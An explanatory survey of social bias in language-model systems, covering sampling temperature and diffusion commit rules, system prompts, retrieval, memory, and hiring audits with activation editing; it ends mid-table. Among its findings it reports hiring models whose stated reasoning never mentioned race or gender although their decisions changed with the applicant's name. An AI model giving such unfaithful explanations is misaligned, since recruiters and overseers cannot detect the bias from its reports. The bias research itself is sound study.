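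Recent findings on temperature are mixed. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write programs that score job candidates, college applicants and patients. Higher temperatures could reduce the share of programs that treated groups unequally, but only in standard models, and the higher temperatures consistently made the code worse. Models trained to reason before answering hardly responded to temperature.

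The improvement in the standard models may be partly an artifact of how bias was measured. Sun and colleagues looked for rules that add or subtract points for a group, so a program too garbled to contain such a rule would count as unbiased. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring only programs that run.

A higher temperature makes rare options of every kind more likely, including nonsense. The resulting loss of quality limits this remedy for prose too, as Slocum and colleagues' stories about doctors showed.

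### Diffusion models and the choice of which word to keep

Diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the network gives probabilities for every blank position, and the sampler draws a token for each but keeps only some of them, leaving the other positions blank. The rule for choosing which tokens to keep is called the commit rule, and ordinary models have no equivalent.

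LLaDA's default rule keeps the positions whose drawn tokens have the highest probabilities. Suppose that at one position "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. The position scores 0.60 if the sampler draws "he" but only 0.40 if it draws "she". A position with "she" is therefore more likely to stay blank, in which case the sampler draws again at the next step. Che and colleagues call this peeking, because whether a token is kept depends on which token was drawn. In one real step, a position where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28, but it ranked third under a rule that ignored the drawn token.

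The size of the distortion follows from a short argument. Let q(v) be the chance of drawing token *v*, a_t(v) the chance that the sampler keeps it at step *t*, and S_t the chance that the position is still blank by then. If the surrounding text does not affect these chances, the probability that the position ends up with *v* is q(v) times the sum of S_t a_t(v) over all steps. For two tokens, the odds are therefore

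P(v) / P(w) = [q(v) / q(w)] × Γ

Γ = Σ S_t a_t(v) / Σ S_t a_t(w)

Γ measures how much more likely the sampler is to keep *v* than *w*. It equals 1 if the rule doesn't depend on the drawn token. If the rule does depend on it and *v* is the more probable token, Γ is at least 1, so this dependence can raise *v*'s share relative to *w*'s but not lower it.

Che and colleagues compared how often LLaDA's sampler kept majority and minority pronouns in similar circumstances, and estimated Γ at about 2.3. Dividing the odds by 2.3 lowers an option's probability from 40% to 22%. At T = 0.5, the low temperature first reduces the 40% option to 31%, and Γ then reduces it to 16%. For Dream, whose rule scores tokens by the sharpened probabilities, they estimated Γ at about 50, with a wide interval from 21 to 185.

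### Why the managers became men

Che and colleagues needed to know what the model would write under faithful sampling so that they could separate the sampler's effect from the model's. They ran the network once on a completely blank row and recorded the probabilities of female and male pronouns at the position most likely to hold the first one, which they call the model's belief. As a check, they generated 120 stories for each of 60 prompts at a temperature of 1, one token per step. The same kind of one-pass reading over all the pronouns in a story predicted the female share with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, of which about 3.2 would be expected from chance.

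For the manager stories, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a female manager, but the default sampler produced women in only 21% of the stories. Peeking alone cannot have caused this drop, because women were the majority option. With Γ = 2.3, peeking should have raised their share from 66% to 82%, and a temperature of 0.5 would have brought it to about 90%. Instead, the odds of a female manager fell by a factor of about seven.

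The formula assumes that the surrounding text has no effect, but here it does. LLaDA's rule also determines the order of writing, since it first fills the positions where its predictions have the highest confidence. When it chooses the pronoun, it has already written other parts of the story, and those words change the pronoun's probabilities. If they lowered the female share at that position from 66% to about 44%, men would be the majority, and temperature and peeking would then be enough to reduce the female share to 21%.

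Order can matter this much even when a model's probabilities are perfectly consistent. Che and colleagues give a numerical example, illustrated here with stories. Suppose 35% of a model's stories have a woman and mention a child, 25% have a woman and no child, 40% have a man and no child, and none have a man and a child. The sampler always takes the most likely option. If it chooses the character first, it picks a woman (60%). If it first chooses whether to mention a child, it picks no child (65%), and then a man, because 40 of the remaining 65 stories have a man. At a temperature of 1 with one token per step, the order would make no difference.

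Several of Che and colleagues' measurements support this explanation for LLaDA. On prompts where the belief was close to even, the female share at the pronoun's position fell by 22 points before the sampler filled it, compared with 4 points under random order. They also saved half-written stories just before the first gendered word and finished them all in random order. Stories begun in order of confidence ended with men 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those begun in random order. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 19 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 29.

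LLaDA's skew toward male characters grew when it generated text faster by filling more positions per step. On the balanced prompts, 55% of characters were men with one position per step and 80% with four. A company that raises this setting to save computing time would also change the gender balance of the characters in its stories.

The manager example is much more extreme than the typical case. Given a belief of 66% women, the relationship between belief and output fitted across the 60 occupations predicts about 60% women in the output, but the observed figure for managers was 21%. For a belief of 20%, it predicts about 4%, so the usual result is an exaggerated stereotype, not a reversal. The mechanism is also less clear in Dream, where the pronoun drifted toward men under random order too.

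These results partly support the view that later stages only expose bias from the data. The order of writing gives early words more influence, but the commit rule does not refer to men, so the skew toward men must come from the model. Still, users saw mostly male managers even though the model's own distribution for managers favored women, so the model's overall leaning does not explain what users saw.

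Bias scores for diffusion models depend on the sampler in other tasks too. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba et al., 2026) tested LLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA, and Dream on 10,000 BBQ-style questions under 24 combinations of commit rule, positions per step and block length (how much of the text the model works on at once). Each model's bias score on ambiguous questions varied by more than 40%, and the ranking of the three models changed with the settings. Training LLaDA on unbiased answers generally lowered its scores, but it could still rank anywhere from first to third depending on the settings. Dream's scores are less reliable at the fastest settings because it often failed to answer in the required format.

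### Changing the commit rule and choosing the pronoun first

A developer can stop LLaDA's rule from peeking by changing one line of code. The original line scores each position by the probability of its drawn token. The replacement uses the highest probability at that position, whichever token the sampler drew:

`s = p.gather(-1, x0[..., None])[..., 0]` becomes `s = p.max(dim=-1).values`

This makes Γ equal to 1 but does not change the order of writing, so it can solve only half of the problem. Raising the temperature helps even less while the peeking rule remains, because the rule rejects the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature produces.

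Fork-First Sampling, the method Che and colleagues propose, deals with both causes by settling the gender before the model writes anything else:

1. Run the network once on the blank row and read the model's belief.
2. Draw a gender, either from that belief or from a chosen target such as 50/50.
3. Write the matching pronoun at the position most likely to hold the character's first "he" or "she".
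4. Let the usual sampler fill in the rest.

The extra pass adds about 2% to the computation for a 48-step story. In the LLaDA results table, the slope measures how strongly the output follows the belief. A slope of 1 means the output reflects the belief faithfully, a higher slope means it exaggerates the belief, and 0 means that occupation no longer affects gender. Che and colleagues had another language model rate fluency from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

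| Method | Slope | Distance from 50% women (points) | Change in fluency | Stories that treat the gender as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 1.80 | 11.6 | 0 | 0.3% |
| One-line change | 1.53 | 8.7 | −0.59 | 0.6% |
| Gender stated in the prompt, half each | 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| Fork-First, from the belief | 1.04 | Not a goal | +0.45 | 0.3% |
| Fork-First, 50/50 target | 0.03 | 0.6 | +0.42 | 0.3% |

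The one-line change helped a little. It also made the text less fluent, except when the model filled one position per step. Stating the gender in the prompt also produced an even split but changed the stories. When asked for a woman mechanic, LLaDA kept repeating that she was a woman mechanic. With a planted "she", it wrote about a mechanic named Sarah who finds a hidden compartment in an engine. The character kept the planted gender in 99% of LLaDA's stories and 98% of Dream's.

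Fork-First Sampling works only when a single known token determines the choice, such as a pronoun or the letter of an answer. It would not directly control names, which often take several tokens. The story experiments also treated gender as binary. Someone still has to choose between the model's belief and an even split, and that belief already follows occupational stereotypes closely.

The model's predicted probabilities can also show that the sampler is not the source of an error. Che and colleagues had LLaDA continue texts about people who use the pronoun "xe". The model assigned 96% of the pronoun probability to the wrong pronouns, and the sampled text used the wrong ones 95% of the time. No commit rule they tried fixed this. Inserting the correct pronoun at the first mention reduced the error rate for the remaining pronouns only to 58%.

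## Experiments on system prompts, retrieval and memory

An application can change a model's answers by adding an instruction, a document or a note about the user to the model's input, even if the weights and sampling rule stay the same. The application's builder can test whether the added text causes bias by removing, moving or replacing it.

### Who writes the instructions

A chatbot's instructions usually come in layers. The model's developer writes general ones, such as a rule to be helpful. The builder of an application adds others, such as a rule to suggest only healthy recipes, and the user then asks what to cook. If the instructions conflict, OpenAI's published rules give priority to the developer, then the application builder, then the user.

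Neumann, Zafar and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* (2025) that each party generally sees only its own layer of instructions. If an application's answers become biased, its builder can't tell whether the cause is the builder's instructions, the developer's or the combination. Asking the model is unreliable. For example, a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to builders on its Azure service tells the model to decline to discuss its rules. A change to these hidden instructions can also affect every user at once, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok.

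*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports the effects of removing the hidden default system prompt from image generators that use a language model to interpret requests. Without the prompt, the language model's text contained far fewer demographic terms, and its internal representations had weaker associations with gender. These representations stayed about as similar to the user's original request as before. The default prompt had therefore added demographic content without making the system noticeably more faithful to the request.

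Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect bias. *Polarization by Default* (2026) had three models select posts from Twitter/X. The models slightly under-represented women when asked for a general selection (a score of −0.033, where 0 means no skew) and slightly over-represented them when asked for controversial posts (+0.011). Both effects are small, and a language model had guessed the posters' genders from their profiles. The political skew was larger and more stable. The models over-represented left-leaning posters by 0.144 under a neutral instruction and by 0.167 when asked for controversial posts.

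### The same fact in two places

Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where a fact about the user appears. They used six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also used 50 demographic descriptors, which covered race, politics, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user, for example as a socialist, and in another, the user's own message did. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

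A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, Neumann and colleagues calculated the range of scores across audiences by subtracting the lowest from the highest. If a model's descriptions of centrists scored from 0.1 for one audience to 0.6 for another, the range would be 0.5. They averaged these ranges over all the groups. The table shows how much larger this average was when the system prompt stated the user's identity than when the user did.

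| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The system prompt produced the larger range in five of the six models, and the difference was greater in the larger model of each pair. When the prompts only hinted at an identity through tastes, habits and values, the difference fell to 0.166 for the larger Claude model and 0.042 for the larger Gemini model.

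The descriptions could change a great deal depending on where the user's identity appeared. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help maintain economic inequality. When the user's message gave the same identity, the model wrote neutrally that centrists draw ideas from both sides.

However, the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. A model that followed the extra instruction might well describe centrists as a socialist would. Larger models may have shown bigger differences simply because they follow instructions better. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would need to test the identity in each place, both with and without the extra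 instruction. The published figures show that a hidden instruction of this kind can slant a model's answers, but not how much of the slant comes from position.

Negative sentiment is also an imperfect measure of bias. A fair description of a group may score as negative because it mentions the discrimination the group faces, while a patronizing one may score as positive. The classifier is also biased, although comparing its scores across conditions cancels out some of the effect. The range depends only on the highest and lowest of many scores, so one odd description can widen it.

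Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

In one transplant scenario with a Black user, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt stated the user's race and A, B, C, D when the user did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. When the system prompt stated the user's race, the model also wrote its answer in an exaggerated imitation of African American speech. This is a clear representational harm that a sentiment score could easily miss.

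In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message. The changes show that irrelevant context affects decisions, much as details about an employer can affect a hiring model. Because the identity belonged to the person asking and not to the patients, the changes don't show that any group would receive fewer organs.

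### How retrieval adds documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to consult when it answers. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the usual steps:

1. **Indexing:** Software splits the documents into chunks, and an embedding model (or embedder) turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
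2. **Retrieval:** The embedder turns the user's question into a vector too, and the software finds the chunks with the most similar vectors.
3. **Augmentation:** The software adds these chunks to the model's input.
4. **Generation:** The model writes an answer.

Bias can enter a retrieval system through the documents, the embedder or the way the model uses the retrieved text. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) varied only a demographic detail in the question and found that the retrieved material changed substantially in 28.5% of cases. Details about race had the largest effect. Two people whose questions differ only in such a detail can therefore get answers based on different documents.

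### Why clean documents did not guarantee fair answers

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early experiment on retrieval and fairness. They tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three tasks: predicting students' reading scores, answering BBQ questions and continuing conversations. For each task, they built retrieval collections with different shares of unfair samples, from 0% to 100%. Bias generally rose with the share of unfair samples, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers.

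They next combined clean documents about one category with biased documents about another. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the collection contained biased documents about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity, even though the documents about race were clean. Different categories affected GPT-4o mini, and biased documents sometimes made answers about an unrelated category fairer. With so many pairs of categories and at most 100 samples in each, some of these effects may be due to chance.

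A fully censored collection, which contained no unfair samples, also reduced fairness. Compared with using no documents, it made all four models less fair at predicting reading scores and increased bias in most categories of the other tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that documents make a model more confident, so it answers "I do not know" less often.

This can raise the bias score even if the model's preference for stereotypes doesn't change. For BBQ questions whose context does not contain the answer, the score is

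(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of definite answers − 1)

where accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's definite answers are stereotyped. If it answers "unknown" 90% of the time, its score is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If documents reduce the "unknown" answers to 60%, the score is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The score has quadrupled, although the model favors the stereotype no more strongly when it names someone.

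Hu and colleagues found fewer "unknown" answers after retrieval, but they built the clean BBQ documents from questions that had definite, correct answers. The collection was balanced for stereotypes but not for whether a question could be answered. The models may therefore have imitated the documents rather than become more confident. Adding documents in which the correct answer is "unknown" would help separate these explanations.

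Neither explanation fits the reading scores, which the models had to classify as high or low. A more likely cause is that girls outscored boys in reading on the 2009 PISA exam, where the scores came from. Accurate records would then lead a model to predict high scores more often for girls, which would be unfair by Hu and colleagues' parity measure.

### Later tests with different documents

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) varied the direction of the bias in the documents. They collected 64,142 sentences from bias datasets, each paired with its opposite, such as the claims that women can't drive and that men can't drive. They then gave 16 models ten sentences at a time from a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or a mixed collection. The table shows gender bias on unanswerable BBQ questions for four of the models (stereotyped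 minus anti-stereotyped answers, in percentage points).

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the score in all 16 models. The documents had much less effect when the question's context contained the answer. Larger models and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, were still affected.

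These results are strong evidence against the view that later stages only expose bias from the training data. Mistral's weights stayed the same, but it favored the stereotype or its opposite depending on which documents it received. The experiment resembles the swapped-corpus test proposed earlier, except that Zhang and colleagues swapped the retrieved documents instead of the training data.

The results also slightly support Hu and colleagues' explanation. Even with anti-stereotyped documents, o4-mini scored higher than it did with no documents, as if any document made it more likely to name someone. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and most models scored lower with anti-stereotyped documents than with none.

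The share of stereotyped sentences retrieved does not determine the score by itself. When searching the mixed collection, a keyword search retrieved 46% stereotyped sentences and GPT-3.5 scored 17.4, while an embedding-based search retrieved 59% and the model scored only 9.8.

In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) criticize earlier work for using documents of only a sentence or two. They retrieved 250-word passages from Wikipedia and from C4, a large collection of web text, and measured the effect on bias in Llama 3 8B. Bias fell in nine of ten categories and rose only for socioeconomic status. They also tested the effect of asking the model to reason step by step.

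| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web passages | 2.31 | 3.53 |

Wikipedia passages alone lowered the overall bias score by 0.39, and reasoning alone raised it by 0.05. Using both raised it by 0.69, although a builder who had tested them separately would have expected the combination to reduce bias. The interaction effect is 3.41 − 2.33 − 2.77 + 2.72 = 1.03, which is larger than either separate effect.

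Parihar and Cheng think that varied passages dilute stereotypes and that reasoning can produce justifications for them. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. Adding passages unrelated to the question would show whether bias fell because of the varied passages' content or just because the input became longer.

### When biases in different components conflict

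A biased component can make a system fairer if it offsets another. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions with many correct answers, such as the name of a famous athlete. They scored the answers from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women) and described the bias of the whole system as

R = sE + L + ε

where *E* is the lean of the retrieved documents, *L* is the model's lean without documents, *s* is the model's sensitivity to the documents and ε covers everything else. If a model has a lean of −0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, and ε is zero, the system is balanced only when *E* is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. A retriever that finds equal numbers of men and women would leave the system at −0.5.

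Kim and colleagues trained embedders with different biases and found that the system's bias changed roughly linearly with the embedder's. A 109-million-parameter embedder could offset the gender bias of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Light training had little effect on retrieval accuracy. Political bias was harder to correct because the models were less sensitive to the documents' political leanings.

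The formula predicts the effect of changing the embedder better than it predicts a system's initial bias. On political questions, where −1 means liberal and 1 means conservative, Llama 8B scored −0.85 without documents, and the original embedder scored −0.43. For any positive sensitivity *s*, *sE* + *L* would be below −0.85. The system combining them scored −0.50, so the unexplained term must be at least 0.35.

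*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar conflict in Llama and Qwen models. Retrieval reduced political bias because the retriever was more balanced than the models, but it increased gender bias because the documents leaned toward men.

### When memory carries a user's prejudice

A memory feature works much like retrieval, but its documents are notes from earlier conversations. These notes can change how a model treats the people a user asks about. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* tested this over 100 simulated messages, inserting a stereotype into up to 30% of them. The experiment combined six models with three memory systems. Every 20 messages, the models scored people in scenarios on topics such as pay, credit and disability. Versions of each scenario differed only in the person's group, and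 the memory systems did not save the scenarios.

The measure of bias was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which is about 4.1 if three groups average 60, 55 and 50 out of 100. This measure barely changed for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, even with frequent stereotypes. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the choice of memory software made a large difference. At the same rate of prejudice, the standard deviation rose by 5.65 points over 80 messages with one memory system and by 1.72 with another.

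Stereotypes about one group could also affect bias against others. When the user expressed only one kind of prejudice, bias in another category increased in 70% of the pairings. Random variation alone should produce increases in about half, so the effect looks real but far from universal. Prejudice about age often reduced other biases, possibly because it made the model focus on efficiency.

Llama 3.2 3B resisted these changes better than larger open models. The study attributes this to its weaker ability to adapt to context, which would also make it less useful as a personal assistant. A simple instruction to ignore biased history reduced the rise by only 4% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% in Claude 3 Haiku with one memory system, partly because the models overcompensated for disadvantaged groups. Having a separate DeepSeek model attach warnings to biased memories cut the rise by 43–55% across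 both models and all three memory systems. Llama 3.2 3B was much less effective in the same role and made the rise larger in three of the six combinations of model and memory system.

### When memory changes how a model treats its user

Memory can also affect the user directly. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is that he will feel joy. The system prompt contained either no user profile or the advantaged or disadvantaged version of one of 30 profiles. The user's background should not matter, because the questions are about other people, and human reviewers helped to remove questions whose answers might reasonably depend on it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

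| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was statistically significant in seven of the 15 models. Six of these did better for advantaged users, while Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. In several models, adding any profile lowered scores more than changing its contents did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 10.8 points with an advantaged profile and only another 2.7 with a disadvantaged one. Distraction by irrelevant information seems to be the larger problem there. In DeepSeek-R1, however, the gap between users was larger than the loss from an advantaged profile.

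Fang and colleagues reduced the gap in two small models by training them on 500 examples that favored ignoring irrelevant profiles. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap went from 5.5 points in favor of advantaged users to 2.3 points against them. Both models also became somewhat worse at following instructions.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured distraction more directly. In its example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, and an assistant recommends fast tracks. The benchmark task is to decide whether a stored preference should be ignored, contribute to the answer or determine it. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5 7B, even though the prompt told the models to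 judge relevance.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results only partly support this, because the smallest model had the lowest score. The benchmark doesn't compare demographic groups, but it helps explain how memory could cause unequal treatment, since a model that uses every stored fact will also use any it has about race or income.

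The form of a stored fact also affects bias. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements of identity and conversation histories, and found that explicit statements generally produced stronger bias and that the gaps between groups varied by cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also warns that conclusions depend on the cue. A test with the note "User is a Black male" may therefore overstate the bias in a system that stores only names, and it wouldn't cover identities that a model infers from a user's writing.

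### Useful personalization and unequal treatment

Fang and colleagues introduce their study with Sarah, a single mother who works two jobs. Suppose Sarah asks an assistant whether to accept a promotion that would require evening shifts. Reminding her to check the cost of childcare would be useful because it takes her circumstances into account. But advising her to decline would be unequal treatment if the assistant would advise a single father in the same position to accept. A paired test can detect this by changing the parent's gender while keeping the jobs, children and income the same.

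The case is harder if men and women in the same circumstances get the same answers. An assistant might give the same cautious advice to every single parent with two jobs and still steer more women than men away from promotions, because most single parents are women. Comparing all women with all men would then show a bias, even though comparing people in the same circumstances would not. Each piece of advice might be sensible, but the advice as a whole could reinforce an existing inequality.

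A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to use memory to add considerations but not to remove options. It could explain the promotion's pay and prospects as well as the childcare problem, and leave the decision to Sarah. The errors that Fang and colleagues measured would still be errors under this compromise, because the right answer about Kevin's feelings does not depend on who asks.

### What carries over from the pretrained model

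Biases in a model's weights can persist despite changes to its prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model linked it to "he" than to "she", first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across the occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models tested. The correlation was also high in models without instruction tuning.

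This is good evidence that prompting preserves the pattern of a model's biases, but their size can change. If the scores for three occupations fell from 40, 20 and −20 to 20, 10 and −10, the correlation would be 1 even though each bias had halved. With the multiple-choice prompt, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% in Llama 3 70B, but only from 29.5% to 28.2% in Falcon 40B.

The pattern was also less stable for some groups. On BBQ questions, the lower bound of the correlation was 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality.

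Sivakumar and colleagues added up to 100 worked examples to the prompts for Llama 3 8B. Bias was about 31% with stereotyped examples and 21% with the same number of anti-stereotyped examples. It fell to 15% when the examples concentrated on the most biased occupations. The correlation with the original pattern never fell below 0.90.

These results support the skeptic's view more strongly for ordinary instructions and examples than for retrieval. The sentences contained no hidden user profile or document arguing for a stereotype, so the model had to rely largely on its own associations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the documents added their own bias, and its direction could reverse. The two results are compatible, and a real application may combine both kinds of input.

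### How well prompt-based fixes work

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, including the correlation between the pattern of bias under each prompt and the original pattern.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Explain stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 0.97 |
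| State that most workers are of the less expected gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| Answer with placeholders first, then with the real terms | 5.7% | 0.69 |

Asking the model to be fair barely helped, and asking for an explanation made the bias slightly worse. Telling the model, for example, that most drummers are women worked much better. The negative correlation shows that such statements partly reversed the stereotypes instead of just removing them. Irrelevant statements, such as that most people are awake, left the bias at about 29%, so the improvement did not come from just adding a sentence.

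The placeholder method hides words that could trigger a stereotype until the model has made an initial prediction. It worked best in Llama 3 8B, but in the other three models the correlation with the original pattern stayed between 0.88 and 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method and found that retrieved documents could stop it from working. Without documents, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's gender bias score from 10.0 to 0.7. With stereotyped documents, the score fell only from 24.0 to 23.0. With these documents, the method eliminated the bias in GPT-3.5 but raised it from 4.6 to 16.8 in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. A builder who tested only without documents could easily have chosen a fix that doesn't work with them.

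Rewriting the documents was more reliable. When GPT-3.5 summarized them in neutral language before they went to the main model, bias scores fell in all four models tested, for example from 24.0 to 18.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. Hu and colleagues had also found that summarizing was the most effective of the retrieval changes they tried, even though they prompted only for a concise summary, without mentioning bias. Additional preference training reduced the effect of stereotyped documents in each of three models, but in Qwen2.5 7B it lowered the bias score only to 21.7.

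## Audits of hiring and other decision systems

A prompt-based fix can work in a short test and fail once the prompt contains documents. The same problem affects audits of decision systems, which check whether changing an applicant's race or gender changes how a model treats them. Recent audits differ in how large a gap they find and sometimes in which group it favors.

### How a correspondence audit works

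In a correspondence audit, a researcher submits applications that are identical except for a name chosen to suggest race or gender. Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points.

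Gao and colleagues replaced the employers with 14 language models and asked each one whether to call a candidate for a phone screen. Most pairs of applications got the same answer, so the gap depends only on the pairs that didn't. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and *n* the number of all pairs, then

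gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model they tested, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *n* was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.12 points in favor of White names. The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses the statistic

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is about 186. If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

The method measures the effect of a name, which isn't quite the effect of race. A name can also suggest income, education or citizenship.

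### Fair in a short prompt, unequal in a realistic one

Early audits of language models used short prompts, and some found that telling the model not to discriminate removed the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still held with prompts more like those an employer would write. The models screened real information technology résumés under names that signaled race and gender. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

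Karvonen and Marks found that four open models, given a short prompt, showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. They then added to the prompt a company's name and location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Adding these details for Meta raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11 and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap reached 12 points in their main results and 15 with particular anti-bias instructions.

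The details interacted in ways that an employer could not easily have predicted. When the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap caused by Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the place of Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

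Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed that language. The anti-bias instructions are another possible cause, since they might make a model overcorrect. Running the realistic prompts without them would test this.

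The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name changed, and again found no mention of the applicant's demographics in its reasoning. A recruiter reading one of these explanations would see an ordinary reason for rejection, and would need to see the paired application to learn that the same résumé had succeeded under another name.

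Removing names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership in a college's alumni network, models favored candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Race and gender often correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations. The method has four steps:

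1. Run the model on short, artificial scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each component by its standard deviation. Rescaled to length 1, the result is a direction **u**.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along **u**.
4. When the model screens a real résumé, move every activation **v** to that midpoint.

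For one attribute, the edit is

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**

Suppose the activations for one group average 2 along the race direction and those for the other average 6, so the midpoint is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 1.8 both move to 4. The components at right angles to that direction stay the same, including most of the model's representation of the applicant's skills.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the directions came from a different dataset. This suggests that race, and not just the colleges' prestige, contributed to that gap. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

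The cost depended on the model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
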